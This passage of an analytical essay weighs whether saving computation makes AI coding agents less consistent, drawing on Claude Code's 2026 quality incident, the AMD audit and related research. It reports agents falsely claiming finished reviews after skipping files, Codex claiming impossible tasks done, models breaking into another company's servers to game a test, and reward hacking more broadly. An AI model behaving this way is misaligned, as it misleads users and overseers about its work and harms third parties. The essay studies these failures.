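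The evidence on numerical precision supports the shortage claim fairly well, since the order of addition matters only because computers round, and higher precision reduced the variation. Quantisation is weaker evidence, because flips measure disagreement between two copies of a model, and each copy could be consistent on its own. As for the optimum claim, accepting some variation may well be the best choice for an operator who wants fast replies, but faster methods of preventing it keep appearing, so we can't assume that the present slowdown is the minimum. None of this supports the selection claim, because engineers, not training, determined the kernels and the number of bits.

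## Claude Code in March and April 2026

Operators also save computation in other ways, and users sometimes notice. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It uses a Claude model to read files, edit them and run commands, often for half an hour or more without help. In March 2026 users began to complain that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated April 23, traces the complaints to three changes.

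| Change | In effect | Models | Intended saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Waiting time, tokens |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, and by mistake on every turn after that | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Waiting time and tokens on resuming |
| Prompt limiting the length of text | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Output tokens |

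### Less reasoning by default

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much less waiting, though the company published no figures. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Users told the company that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic now calls the change the wrong tradeoff. Yang and colleagues made similar cuts to reasoning under controlled conditions, whereas Anthropic's change had no control group.

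### A memory bug that used more tokens

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. The server also caches the results of processing the conversation so that it doesn't have to repeat that work on every turn. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and the server then has to process everything again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a user who returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and uses up a large part of their usage allowance on the next message.

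Anthropic's engineers wanted to make that message cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, when the cache was useless anyway. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. For example, the model might work out that a strange-looking line of code prevents a crash, and leave it alone. A few turns later it would still see the line but not the reason for it, so it might investigate the line again or remove it. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted.

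The bug also raised costs, because the cache works only for text that is unchanged from the beginning. Once the program deletes an earlier block, the server has to process everything after it as new text, which costs about ten times as much as cached text. Anthropic believes that these cache misses explain separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. The company took over a week to find the cause, and it didn't estimate in its postmortem how much worse the model's work became.

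### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. The new prompt included an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. When the complaints continued, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

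That is the postmortem's only figure for lost quality. It is one result from a larger set, so chance may have contributed, although the same drop in two models makes that less likely. It also doesn't measure consistency.

The programmer Simon Willison concluded that the software around the models was at fault, not the models themselves (Willison, 2026). People disagree more about the motive. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power, and a spokesperson's denial that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. The motive doesn't matter much for the shortage claim, since the first two changes took away reasoning or memory, and the third limited the text that the model could write for itself to read later.

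### The AMD audit

On April 2, before Anthropic had explained anything, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint with an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (quoted in PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the analysis, which compares three periods, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

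| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The third row is the closest thing to a count of contradictions in this episode, though each reversal is a contradiction that the model detected.

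The audit is weak evidence about the three changes, mainly because its dates match theirs poorly. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The logs end on April 1, so they cover only a week of the memory bug and none of the word limits. InfoQ therefore overstates the match when it says the symptoms "align closely" with the three causes.

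The work also changed. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The percentages in benvanik's tables imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. Reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the first week of the logs to 6.3 in the second. Both weeks were in what the audit calls the good period, so this ratio can fall a long way without anyone complaining. Most of the January logs were lost.

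Vanik had built a filter that stopped the model from quitting when it used phrases such as "good stopping point". The audit, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, reports that the filter fired 173 times after March 8, but its counts by category add up to 149 and its counts by day to 176. The audit also highlights that the filter never fired before March 8, but this means little because Vanik added each phrase in response to an incident.

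Cherny objected that Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning from users but had not reduced it. Hiding it can't account for the whole decline, because the audit estimates that the median block of reasoning had already shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, when users could still see all of it.

The audit also argues that shallow reasoning doesn't save computation overall, because a model that gets things wrong has to try again. Ten attempts with 200 tokens of reasoning use as many reasoning tokens as one attempt with 2,000, and each attempt has to process the conversation again. The principle is sound, and any calculation of the computation a network saves should include retries. The audit's figure for the waste is much less convincing. It reports 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February, but its other tables imply more than ten tool calls per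 request in early February, compared with about two over the whole period, so the February request count is probably incomplete.

### Turns with no reasoning at all

Opus 4.6 arrived in early February with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model determine how much to reason on each turn instead of a fixed budget doing so. The timing of this change fits the start of the decline in Laurenzo and Vanik's logs better than that of any of the three changes in the postmortem, which doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause.

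Cherny gave some evidence about this on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He had read five transcripts from a user whose sessions all ran at high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented things, including a software version and a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to certain turns, and suggested a setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget.

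This bears directly on the selection claim, because the model could have reasoned on those turns and didn't. But the evidence is five transcripts that a user picked because they had gone wrong, and Cherny didn't report rerunning the bad turns with reasoning forced on. One user replied that the setting made a huge difference, while another tried it and kept getting poor results. Laurenzo's team had also tested the effort settings, and according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she said that no combination of them changed the model's bias towards the easiest path.

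### Files that agents don't open

Complaints about "lazy" agents go well beyond this incident. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a case in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. Claude Code reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11.

That is a second-hand story about one user, but a September 2026 study suggests such cases are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted into every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as touched if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else, so an agent could pass without reading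 any file properly.

Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, touching every file in 47% of its runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its 40 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that it had missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that touched every file.

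The agents could have done more. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are extra copies of a model that work on parts of the task. Coverage was higher when they required subagents. This is better evidence of unused capacity than anything from Claude Code's users. However, each model ran with its usual software and instructions, so the operator's settings may have caused some of the skipping.

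An agent that opens 11 files and claims to have read 80 contradicts the record of tool calls in its own context. It could have saved the same amount of reading without contradicting that record by writing "I opened 11 of the 80 files". A preference for less processing can therefore explain the skipped files, but not the false claim.

### Rewards for looking finished

One possible explanation is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training in a way the designers didn't intend. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that opens 11 files but claims to have opened 80 gets the same score as one that opens all 80, and a higher score than one that admits to opening 11. Training then favours the false claim even if there is no pressure to save computation. It favours skipping the files only if it also penalises the extra work, or if a shorter route is easier to learn. The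 pressures to make false claims and to skip work can act together, but they have different remedies. A grader that checked the tool calls could stop false claims from raising the score and still leave the agent with a reason to skip files and admit it.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. This fits reward hacking better than an attempt to save computation, because no amount of extra computation would have completed the impossible tasks. Reward hacking can also take far more work than doing the task honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to game the test.

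Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, treats laziness as a form of reward hacking, but he also told Nolan that companies train models to solve problems without "too much compute, for obvious economic reasons". Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, was more specific. He said that human graders used to prefer long answers because they looked thorough, that developers then rewarded brevity to cut costs, and that models pushed too far in that direction do less than users ask. If so, training selects for less work, as the selection claim requires. Neither presented measurements, and reasoning models that set their own length on mathematics problems reason for too long more often than too briefly. An experiment could settle much of this by training copies of one agent with different length penalties, and with graders that either can or can't see the tool calls.

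AI developers have started to measure the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a test for "lazy investigation". Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's equivalent document for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviour found in coding work.

The three changes to Claude Code give the shortage claim some practical support, most clearly in the memory bug, where the model lost the reasons for its own edits. However, Anthropic published only one figure, for a change that limited text, and nobody measured consistency before and after. The incident doesn't support the optimum claim, because Anthropic decided that the lower effort setting was the wrong tradeoff, and the memory bug wasted tokens in a change meant to save them. The unopened files and the turns without reasoning are the best support so far for the selection claim, but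 only as it applies to doing less work. The false reports that followed saved no computation or memory compared with honest ones, and reward hacking explains them better.
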